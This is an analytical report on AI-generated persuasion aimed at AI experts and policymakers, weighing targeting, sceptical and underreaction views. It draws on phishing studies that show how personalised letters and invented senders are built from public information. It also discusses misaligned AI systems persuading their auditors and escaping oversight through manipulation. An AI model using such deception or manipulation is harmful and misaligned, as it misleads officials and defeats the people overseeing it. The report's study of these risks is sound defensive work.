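# Targeted AI-generated persuasion of experts and policymakers and its effect on AI policy

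## How beliefs about AI reach policy, and where generated text could enter

Targeted AI-generated persuasion means using a language model to change a chosen person's beliefs with a message the model tailors to facts about that person. It matters for AI policy because governments learn what AI can do from a fairly small number of people. If somebody could change those people's beliefs cheaply and without their noticing, the rules for AI might be based on false beliefs about the technology.

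In a hypothetical case, an adviser to a legislative committee is working on a bill that would make AI companies test their strongest models for hacking ability before release. The adviser has published two articles doubting that the models can do much that a competent hacker cannot. The adviser then receives a letter from someone who has evidently read both articles. The sender concedes that one of the adviser's criticisms was fair, works through the remaining doubts with references, and concludes that the bill should cover far more models. The letter is courteous and better informed than most of the adviser's mail, and after reading it the adviser rewrites the briefing note. A language model wrote the letter in under a minute, from the two articles and a few lines of instruction, for a client who is not named in the letter.

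The letter is generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote, whether or not the reader knows it. The people at risk from such letters are experts and officials, and the two groups overlap. Experts are the researchers, model evaluators, laboratory staff and policy analysts whose judgement of AI others rely on. Officials are elected politicians and their staff, civil servants and regulators.

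### Why officials borrow their picture of AI

The companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped guide, describes how developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems they found and their models' results on internal tests. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public.

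Even outsiders invited to examine a company's evidence may be unable to publish much of it. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves officials with little of the argument to check before they trust the conclusion. Even the full evidence would not have settled everything, because METR thought that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

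Few people in government can interpret even the public part. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that less than 1 percent of AI PhDs go into government. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that almost all the expertise needed to govern the most advanced systems is in the firms under regulation, which makes it easier for those firms to bend the rules in their own favour. Officials also cannot always try the technology themselves. McDaniel reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), that US Senate offices had chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the regulatory debate. Specialists also disagree about some of the basic facts. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance,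 mentions in its *Annual Report 2025* live debates over how much AI is raising productivity and how American and Chinese companies compare.

So officials rely on other people's accounts of AI. Companies and independent testers publish reports on models, advisers summarise them, committees call witnesses, and the press and lobbyists provide further information. Many of these channels carry information from the same few firms. The heads of OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD and the computing provider CoreWeave attended a Senate committee hearing in May 2025, along with the president of Microsoft. Quartz (2026), citing disclosures that the watchdog group Issue One reviewed, reported that OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million, more than three times what Anthropic had spent a year earlier.

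Companies' accounts can overstate or understate what their models can do. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) complain that firms test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. An official who dismissed every developer's announcement as boasting would have misjudged this case.

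### What has to happen before a message does harm

For the letter in the example to damage policy, six things must happen in order:

1. The message reaches its target.
2. The target reads it.
3. A belief about AI changes.
4. The belief enters advice or public statements.
5. A decision changes.
6. The decision is worse for it.

Each step can fail, and later sections test each one against the evidence. A finding about one step, such as the result of a persuasion experiment, does not carry over to the next.

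Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. A named adviser with a public email address is easier to reach than a mass audience, but has limited attention. Some congressional offices already use AI to sort constituent mail, so software may process a message before anyone reads it.

The letter then has to convince the adviser. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) borrows four factors in persuasion from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues: who is communicating, what the message contains, what the audience is already disposed to believe, and whether the effect lasts. A model given the adviser's articles can do a lot to improve the content and fit it to what the adviser already believes. It can do less about the communicator, because a stranger has no reputation, which is one reason a sponsor might invent a sender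 who has one. Bengio and colleagues observe that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory, and that competing viewpoints may limit any one source's influence. Both points apply to an adviser, who has something to lose by being wrong and has colleagues who will argue back.

A change in belief may also not change what a person does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI models moved participants to act. The actions measured included signing real petitions and donating to charity. However, the size of the effect on attitudes was not correlated with the size of the effect on behaviour. The participants were not advisers, and signing a petition is very different from writing a briefing note. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume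 that changing an expert's mind changes their advice.

Past that point, the outcome depends on many other people, and ideas do not always have the effect their authors intended. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, to win support for socialism, and got food safety standards instead. The last step can also fail because the letter was right and the adviser had been mistaken, in which case the bill improves.

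If each of the six steps had an even chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, about one message in 64 would get through all six. Messages cost little, so a sender could try many times, and a hundred independent attempts would give roughly a 79 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be independent, though, because letters about the same bill go to people who talk to each other, and one exposed forgery could put all of them on guard. Nobody has measured the true probabilities for the whole sequence.

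### Chatbots as another way in

Unlike a letter, a chatbot doesn't have to compete for an official's attention, because the official chooses to consult it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In it, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues.

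The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One aide described a subcommittee that had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT on long drives, compared it to sitting with an expert who may not be fully correct but will "put you on the right path". According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, congressional staff and outside groups also draft legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and the House's own lawyers now spend longer repairing those drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

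None of this is targeted persuasion, because the staffer chose the question and there may be no sponsor behind the answer. It would become targeted persuasion if the company that trains the model, or an outsider who corrupts the material the model draws on, shaped the answers for particular readers. Congress is deciding how to regulate these companies, so they would benefit from answers about AI policy that were slanted in their favor.

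There is little sign so far that chatbots have changed lawmakers' positions. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a blog analysis of bills and the congressional record, Decker found that AI had made speeches wordier and less specific but had not changed policy positions. Decker had Claude score the texts on five ideological dimensions, such as economic and social policy. A member's view of what AI can do could change considerably without affecting any of these scores, so the finding offers little reassurance about AI policy.

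### Argument, deception and manipulation

Suppose the adviser's letter did its work. Whether anything wrong happened depends on how, and three versions of the letter bring out the difference.

In one version, the generated text cites real test results that the adviser had missed, represents them fairly, and draws a conclusion that follows from them. This is persuasion by sound argument, and an adviser should be open to it.

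Another version of the letter is deceptive. It might invent a result, but more likely it cites only genuine references and leaves out the four tests that the models failed, because an omission is much harder to catch. Even a careful reader who checks every citation and finds it accurate can be misled this way.

In the remaining version, the sender manipulates the adviser, bypassing their judgement instead of giving them good or bad material to assess. The sender poses as a former student of someone the adviser admired, keeps up a warm correspondence for two months, and then presses for a change on the evening before the bill's deadline. This is manipulation even if all the facts in the letter are true.

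Bengio and colleagues draw a similar outer boundary. They define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They add that researchers disagree about where the line runs in practice. The line is hard to draw because the same act can be both polite and a persuasive technique, as when a letter opens by conceding the adviser's best point.

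A letter to a policy adviser can be accurate or misleading whether a person or a model wrote it. A constituent who knows the subject but writes poorly might use a model to make a sound case clearly, which would help the adviser. But if the true author is hidden, advisers may be unable to allow for that author's interests, as they can when they read a letter from a company. If the company's text instead appears to come from an independent academic who does not exist, the adviser is deceived about its source even if every sentence is correct, and will probably give it more weight than it deserves.

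### Who might want to change expert beliefs, and in which direction

A sponsor could gain as much by persuading experts to underestimate AI's power as by persuading them to overestimate it, though discussion of the danger often assumes overestimation. The table lists what various parties might gain from each error. These gains are inferred from the parties' interests and are not evidence that anyone has acted on them.

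| Possible sponsor | Gain if officials overrate AI | Gain if officials underrate AI |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Investment, public contracts, costly licensing rules that small rivals cannot meet | Lighter regulation and fewer outside tests |
| A competitor | Restrictions on the other firm's model | Contracts that the other firm would have won |
| A foreign state | A rival government that slows its own industry or spends on the wrong defences | A rival that leaves its networks and laboratories exposed |
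| A campaign group | Support for a pause or a ban | Support for leaving AI alone, or for putting other problems first |
| An AI system with its own aims | Wider use, on the strength of its supposed abilities | Less monitoring |

A single sponsor may want some readers to overestimate AI and others to underestimate it. A developer, for example, gains if investors think its model is extraordinary and legislators think it is harmless. Campaigners differ in that most of them presumably believe what they say, but they are tempted to pick the most alarming or most soothing evidence for it.

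Burtell and Woodside expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise. They also warn that if the law bars companies from certain persuasive systems, the advantage may pass to states and criminals.

The AI system in the last row needs no human sponsor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that systems with misaligned objectives (aims their developers did not intend) could use persuasion to sway important decisions, including those of the people who audit them. Bengio and colleagues also list manipulation as one way a system might escape oversight. Both warnings concern what could happen. The first paper's persuasion experiments included conversations on social and political issues, a different task from persuading an auditor that a model is safe.

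Generated text can change an expert's view of AI without anyone intending it to. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with it, Lemoine came to believe that the model was sentient. Google rejected the claim and put him on leave, and he made it public. Burtell and Woodside treat this as unintended persuasion, and for that reason they define AI persuasion by its effect on the user's beliefs, not by intent. In terms of the six steps, generated text changed the mind of a technically trained insider, who then spoke publicly, but Google, the first institution in a position to act on his claim, did not accept it.

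## Three views of the danger

People who have thought about AI and persuasion disagree about how worrying a letter like the adviser's is. Some think experts and officials are the most rewarding people to target (the targeting view). Others think generated text adds little to the distortion that lobbyists, money and commercial hype already cause (the sceptical view). A third group thinks officials are more likely to err by dismissing AI than by overrating it, and that talk of manipulated experts could encourage them to dismiss it (the underreaction view).

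Few people have written specifically about the persuasion of AI experts. Most of the arguments for each view began as arguments about voters, lobbying or AI systems that escape control. Together they make fairly strong cases, but an author who supplies one premise may not accept the others, and some authors supply premises for more than one view.

### Experts and officials as efficient targets

The targeting view has five premises:

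1. A small number of people decide AI policy or supply the beliefs on which others decide it.
2. Those people publish their opinions, so a stranger can find out what they think and what they doubt.
3. A language model can turn that material into a letter for one reader at almost no cost.
4. Education and professional standing do not make anyone immune to persuasion, and models are getting better at it.
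5. A persuaded expert goes on to persuade others, who trust the expert more than they would trust the sponsor.

If all five hold, a sponsor who wants to change AI policy should write to a few hundred people and leave the public alone.

Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, described automated lobbying only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, before much of the technology it needs existed. They contrasted it with the crude flooding of public consultations, such as the million or more machine-drafted comments that the US communications regulator probably received on net neutrality. The system they imagined would first map who influences whom in a legislature and find the member with the most leverage over, say, corporate taxation. It might look for members who have influence with the leadership but a low public profile, since fewer lobbyists compete for their attention.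 It would concentrate on undecided committee members while a bill was in committee, then turn to the majority party before the floor vote. A chatbot would then write letters to the chosen legislators. Sanders and Schneier thought the system's effectiveness would depend on both sending a good letter and choosing the right legislator to receive it.

They worried most about speed and price. Human lobbyists take decades to learn their trade, so their skill is scarce and expensive. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a companion article in which the pair discussed "microlegislation", small changes to a bill that legislators hardly notice and that earn a client a lot of money. They thought a team of lobbyists might need days or weeks to draft and compare such changes, while AI could do it immediately and cheaply. Much of this was a forecast, and they said precise targeting was still missing in early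 2023.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest defence of the first premise, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, because the leaders influence everyone below them. They are concerned with a rogue AI, a system that pursues its own aims outside human control. They suppose that it would be far more persuasive than any person, with an advantage like that of an intelligent adult over a child. Such a system might offer a dictator technological or political gains in exchange for help.

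Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also see a risk for the persuader, because some people are harder to persuade than others and a failed attempt may give away part of the plan. A careful system could reduce that risk by first building trust over a long time, or by only slightly nudging someone who is already choosing between two options. Legislatures spread power more widely than dictatorships do, so the argument applies to them less directly. But if a whole committee relies on one adviser for a technical subject, that adviser's role on that subject is similar to a leader's.

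*Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (Steinhardt, 2026) supports the fourth premise. Steinhardt defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions. Many of those harmed so far, though not all, were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental health problems. As exceptions, Steinhardt cites a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup who wired $25.6 million in 15 transactions after a video call with scammers, who used live deepfakes to impersonate the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Steinhardt also cites a well-respected investor in OpenAI who appears to have developed delusions while using a chatbot. Steinhardt expects more and more people to become vulnerable as models improve, and in the worst case everyone.

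The Arup employee believed in a false identity, and the investor seems to have lost touch with reality. Neither was weighing an argument about policy. Their cases are good evidence that a professional career does not protect people from deception or delusion, but an expert might still be able to resist a misleading argument about their own subject. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, which also calls for developers to take the problem seriously, describes research on AI's cognitive effects as still ad hoc and fragmented.

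Researchers who work on AI safety may be the easiest experts to study, because many of them explain on public forums what they believe and what would change their minds. In the discussion under Steinhardt's post, for example, one reader did not know whether anyone could simulate human reactions well enough to test models on them. Another was mostly unimpressed by AI persuasion today but doubted that this would last. A sponsor who wanted to alarm or reassure either reader could tell from these comments which doubts to address. Some of these researchers advise governments and AI companies, and they read one another closely, so a change in one researcher's opinion could spread to all of these groups.

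### What 200 letters would cost

The targeting view depends on comparing costs. Letters of this kind have no standard price, so the figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to check.

| Campaign | Assumed cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 advisers, letters by a language model | $1 for the model and $30 for half an hour of human checking | $6,200 |
| 200 advisers, letters by a human policy writer | Two days' work at $500 a day | $200,000 |
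| 1 million voters, online advertisements | Ten showings at $20 per thousand | $200,000 |

On these figures, reaching an adviser with generated text costs $31 and reaching a voter costs 20 cents, so one adviser costs as much as 155 voters. If advisers and voters were equally easy to persuade, the letters would be the better purchase when one persuaded adviser is worth more to the sponsor than 155 persuaded voters. That threshold rises in proportion to how much harder advisers are to persuade, so if they are ten times as hard, it is 1,550 voters. For a technical bill that most voters will never hear of, persuading the person who writes the committee's briefing note is probably worth more than that.

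With a human writer the threshold rises from 155 to 5,000. Sponsors often still find that worth paying, which is why lobbying flourished long before language models. The human-written letters in the table cost a fifth of what OpenAI reportedly spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, so the saving would matter little to a company of that size. It matters more to sponsors who could not afford such a campaign before, such as a small campaign group or an individual. Sanders and Schneier hoped that cheap strategy might give powerless people some lobbying power. But they expected the biggest institutions to gain most, because lobbying also takes money for campaign contributions and insiders with access to legislators.

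The calculation leaves out most of what decides whether a campaign works. It includes the cost of sending the letter, but an adviser may never read it. The table also omits the consequences of getting caught and the work of building a believable false identity, which might take months. It treats persuading voters only as another way to spend the money, although legislators also follow public opinion. A letter could be more effective per dollar than advertising and still achieve almost nothing, because political advertising persuades very few people.

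### Why sceptics expect generated text to add little

Sceptics begin with the weakness of political advertising. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, note that the 2024 US presidential election involved $1.35 billion of advertising on Google and Meta, then review evidence that such advertising has little effect. One team of political scientists combined 40 earlier field experiments (randomised tests in people's ordinary settings) and ran nine more. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

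The sceptical view generalises from this record:

1. A message does nothing until somebody notices it, and attention is scarce.
2. People with firm opinions revise them only slightly, and seldom for long.
3. Readers judge a message by its source as well as its content, and a language model cannot supply a reputation.
4. Misleading material was cheap and plentiful before language models, so making more of it changes little.
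5. Lobbying, money and commercial hype already give officials a distorted picture of AI.

Simon and Altay argue that the main bottleneck is people's attention, which does not grow when text becomes easier to produce. They also doubt that personalizing messages adds much, a claim that experiments can test. They observe that a poor video from an old smartphone has far more impact when the BBC shares it than a polished video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that trusted sources have strong reasons to avoid misleading people, since exposure would ruin most of them. Experts also depend on their reputations, which should make them careful about repeating what a stranger tells them.

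Work by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan supports the fourth premise. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case in a collection of AI uses in the 2024 elections. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than its supply.

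Simon and Altay also argue that experts exaggerated what AI would do to elections. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86 percent were seriously worried that AI would spread falsehoods, and 79 percent that it would help people manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Other prominent people predicted that AI would wreck the elections of 2024. Yet Meta reported that AI had generated less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers found on its platforms during that year's elections, and the Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. The survey alone does not show that the researchers were wrong, because someone can worry about false information without predicting how it will affect a particular vote. Better evidence comes from an expert working group whose members all admitted, after following the subject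 for a year, that they had expected AI to play a bigger part.

Simon and Altay's explanation does not depend on a hidden sponsor. Companies attract customers and investors by describing their technology as powerful, even frightening. Researchers gain attention and funding by making bold claims. Journalists and other influential people treat computer scientists as a kind of "high priest", although knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on elections. Politicians want to look active. Simon and Altay also accept that some concern is sincere, especially among people who have watched others use digital technology against democracy. If experts can mislead themselves and each other this way, protecting their inboxes from generated letters would not solve most of the problem.

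They say they want much better data, and they think the evidence so far rules out large effects on elections but not subtle ones. The evidence is also limited because it covers the models of 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Sceptics blame the AI industry for distorting AI policy. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) complain of some three years of proclamations from Silicon Valley boardrooms that AI will eliminate half the workforce within a decade, or that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across almost all tasks) will arrive by 2027. These claims, they write, shaped policy conversations in Washington and Brussels and supplied the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Carnegie Endowment (2023) had warned that leaders were poorly equipped to judge claims about AI because the media and investors reward hype. It attributed much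 of the urgency about superintelligence to people extrapolating from a recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better models. That trend has since continued, so this part of the argument now looks weaker than the part about incentives.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to expert estimates such as a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. They think such numbers are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", which governments might mistake for measurement and act on. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor also warned against speculative AI policy and said that people were adopting AI more slowly and unevenly than the hype implied.

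Some of the sceptics' reasoning about voters does not apply to advisers. Simon and Altay stress that good data on a voter's private opinions is hard to get, but experts publish their opinions. They also cite a survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, whereas more than a quarter of the policymakers in the Penta Group survey said that AI informs their views. The surveys used different questions in different years, but the results suggest that officials may be more open to generated text than voters were.

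The premise about firm opinions is harder to judge. Simon and Altay themselves say that most people change their minds radically when shown the correct solution to a logical or factual problem. An AI model's capabilities are largely a factual question, unlike party loyalty, so experts may change their minds about them more easily than voters change their vote. But a busy adviser is probably at least as short of attention and as distrustful of strangers as anyone else.

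People tend to think others are easier to influence than they are themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay use this effect to explain why so many people fear AI propaganda. But it could support either side, because it might equally explain why an expert would take no precautions against such propaganda.

Sceptics can still accept that AI is able to persuade. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that the best models can change opinions, mostly by assembling dense and compelling arguments. He is more worried that governments, parties and news organisations will use AI carelessly and lose the public's trust, and that elected leaders with authoritarian instincts can break the rules with impunity. He calls AI's persuasive power "frankly the least of anyone's problems" by comparison.

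### Why dismissing AI may be the larger error

Both the targeting view and the sceptical view can lead an official to discount what experts say about AI, either because somebody may have manipulated the experts or because the experts may be repeating hype. People who hold the underreaction view think this discounting is the more dangerous habit. Their case runs as follows:

1. AI has improved faster than most outsiders expected, and expert warnings about it have often proved right or too mild.
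2. Officials remember technologies that disappointed, so they are inclined to dismiss such warnings anyway.
3. Some harms from AI could be extreme, and preparation has to begin before anyone can prove that they are coming.
4. When a possible harm is that large and its probability unknown, too much caution is a cheaper mistake than too little.
5. It is easy to allege that someone has manipulated an expert and hard to disprove it, so the allegation gives officials an excuse to ignore unwelcome advice.

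*Beyond the AI hype*, by the Centre for Future Generations, collects doubts the think tank heard from policymakers and others. Some asked whether AI was really improving or only getting better at taking tests. Others had seen hype cycles before and asked why this one should be different. The centre considers some of these doubts well founded but thinks others underestimate how unusual current progress is. METR doubted that Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold, which is the kind of evidence that supports the centre's view.

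*AI is Not Normal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. It accepts that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness, that a capable model may still be unreliable, and that institutions adopt new technology slowly where safety is at stake. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor make arguments that understate AI's impact, even though they deny understating it.

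The dispute over risk estimates is sharper. Narayanan and Kapoor attack them, and Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events are useful and can help with policy. Hickman, who disclosed having worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, is partly defending the forecasting trade. There is still a good argument for making such estimates. An official who refuses to estimate a danger and then does nothing has also guessed how likely it is, but nobody can examine the guess because the official never states it.

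Bengio, Cohen and colleagues defend the fourth premise with the precautionary principle. They argue that if a catastrophe would be extremely severe and nobody can establish how likely it is, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. They cite research on dangerous pathogens and proposals to engineer the climate as fields that have applied the principle. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of this kind.

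Some sceptics accept part of the argument for precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk it may be too late, but they add that governments must set priorities and do not, for example, spend much time on alien invasions. Simon and Altay think it entirely possible that overreacting to AI's risks does less harm on average than underreacting, but they object that attention to AI draws attention away from other causes of democratic failure.

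The fifth premise is an inference that none of these authors argues for directly. The nearest parallel is in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, where Simon and Altay warn that voters who believe AI has corrupted an election may reject the result even if AI hardly affected it. They also list the "liar's dividend" among the common fears about AI, meaning that politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. A company facing an unwelcome safety report could similarly hint that the evaluator had been reading machine-written letters from a rival, which the evaluator would find hard to disprove. Campaigners could hint the same about an expert who found a model harmless.

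The targeting view and the underreaction view are compatible. The rogue AI that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe would seek more data centres and less regulation, so it would presumably try to persuade leaders that there was little to fear. If it succeeded, the effect would look like complacency.

### Five questions that divide them

Evidence could settle most of the disagreement. It comes down to five questions:

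1. Does fitting a message to its reader make it more persuasive? If it does not, the cheapness of tailoring matters much less, although a strong argument might still work on many readers without any tailoring.

2. Do experts and officials respond to such messages as the public does? Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from voters. Experts may be quicker to spot a bad argument, but they may also be more willing to follow one that looks good.

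3. Are experts' claims about AI inflated, in the sense that they go beyond the evidence available at the time? Sceptics think many are, and people who fear underreaction think many have been too mild. Both could be right about different claims, for instance if experts overrated AI's effect on elections and underrated its skill at hacking. Even clear proof of inflation would not reveal whether generated text had caused it.

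4. Do expert claims move policy? If officials mainly follow money, party and public opinion, a sponsor gains little by persuading experts, and inflated claims do little harm.

5. Which error costs more, overrating AI or underrating it? Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion if the danger is real. On average the measure pays for itself if the danger has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. A letter that moves an adviser's estimate from 0.5 percent to 2 percent reverses the advice, while a letter that moves it from 20 percent to 30 percent changes nothing. Whether the reversal does harm depends on the true probability, and for the gravest risks that is the number on which experts disagree most.

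## How a message is built from public information, and what has been attempted

Software can now do most of the work behind a letter like the adviser's. It can gather what the reader has published, work out what the reader cares about and doubts, pick a sender and an argument, draft the letter, and answer any reply. Researchers have automated and tested most of these stages, mainly to study phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to get people to open a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing is phishing that uses details about one particular person. A spear-phishing email is produced in much the same way as a targeted letter, but the phisher needs only one click, while the letter has to remain convincing after the adviser has thought about it.

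### From a name to a letter

A personalized message is built from whatever its recipient has made public. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) built a system that started with only a work email address, searched the web for it and read the first few results. When they tested it on the staff of a German university, it found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. It found nothing on the rest, but policy advisers can rarely stay out of public view.

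The system then condenses what it found into a profile. A phisher mostly wants to know where somebody works and what would interest them. A persuader would also want to know the reader's doubts and what kind of evidence the reader finds convincing. The phishing researchers had no reason to look for doubts, so their results don't show how well a model can infer them. Identifying the adviser's doubts would be easy, because the two articles state them.

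Some profiles contain mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) judged their tool's profiles accurate and useful for 88 percent of participants. For 4 percent, the tool had described the wrong person. Participants had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made them easier to find than they would have been by name alone.

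An incorrect detail can make a message less convincing than no detail would. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, the name of a co-worker and a project they shared. A language model then wrote phishing emails using different amounts of this information, and the participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing they were. Each of three added layers of detail raised the rating by an average of 2.4 points out of 100, so the most detailed emails scored only about 7 points higher than the least detailed. Participants said that details which fitted their routine made an email believable, while vague or incorrect details, or a request that would normally have come through another channel, made them suspicious.

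The letter also needs a sender. Czybik and colleagues gave a model a short list of invented people from bodies such as conferences and research institutions, and let it pick whoever suited the reader. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the model made up the sender itself, and participants rated emails from a named person who mentioned their co-worker higher than emails from a department. The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a proper test. In a letter about policy, the sender has to suit the argument. A reader might accept an account of a model's alarming behaviour from a former laboratory employee but not from a retired civil servant.

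Drafting is the cheapest stage. The German system took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per person to go from the search to the finished email. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to do the same work by hand, though they timed themselves on only four targets.

Building the system costs more than running it. Heiding and colleagues put the development work at about 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage, in the journal version of their study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). A phisher can spread that cost over many thousands of targets, but there are far fewer AI policy advisers. Spread over the 200 advisers in the earlier example, it adds about $81 to the $31 per letter, for a total of $112. That is still far below the $1,000 the example assumed for a human writer. Coding models have also improved enough since the study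 that development would probably take much less time.

The phishing experiments ended with the first email, so they provide no evidence on the last stage, replying, which may matter most for persuasion. An adviser who is half convinced may write back with an objection, and a model can answer at once with material chosen to address it. But the model also has to keep a false identity consistent for weeks, and at any point the adviser may suggest a phone call or ask a colleague who the sender is.

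### What the phishing experiments measured

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of phishing email. Twelve percent of those who received ordinary spam clicked on the link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The 2026 journal version covers the same 101 people, so it is not a second confirmation.

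Each of these percentages is based on about 25 people. The AI working alone got 14 clicks from 26 recipients, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 35 and 71 percent. The sample is large enough to show that the AI emails beat ordinary spam, which got 3 clicks from 26, but too small to show that AI matches human experts. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because they wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI wrote a new one for each person. In addition, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72 percent, while the other 13 got about five clicks.

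The German experiment was much larger and its click rates were much lower. Czybik and colleagues sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 employees, and 10.0 percent clicked. About 4 percent clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher also wrote to 100 employees by hand, with five minutes to read about each and two minutes to write, and 24 percent clicked. The AI probably did worse than the researcher partly because the team used small models that run on an attacker's own computer, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

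Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that figure overstates the effect. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less than other people did. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred employees with public profiles, who make a fairer comparison group. The table pools the two kinds of generic email and counts only delivered emails.

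| Amount of public information | Clicked on AI-personalised email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Middle | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Most | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Across all three groups, personalisation raised the click rate from about 6 percent to about 10 percent, but it made almost no difference among the people with the most public information. This fits poorly with the view that experts are easy to target because they publish so much.

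The researchers suggest that the models handled long profiles badly. A model given a few facts repeated them in the email, but a model given many paraphrased them and drifted off the subject, which made the email less personal. If they are right, the protection a long profile gave was temporary, because stronger models handle long material far better. In a small trial, ChatGPT did produce better profiles than the local models. Well-known academics may also get so many flattering invitations that they ignore them, in which case a better model would help less. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

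A click shows that someone was trusting or curious enough to open a link. In terms of the six steps, it shows that the message arrived and got some attention, but not whether it changed a belief. The evidence on arrival is also partial, because the German team had the university's spam filter let their emails through. When they separately exposed the filter to 3,949 of the emails, it flagged one.

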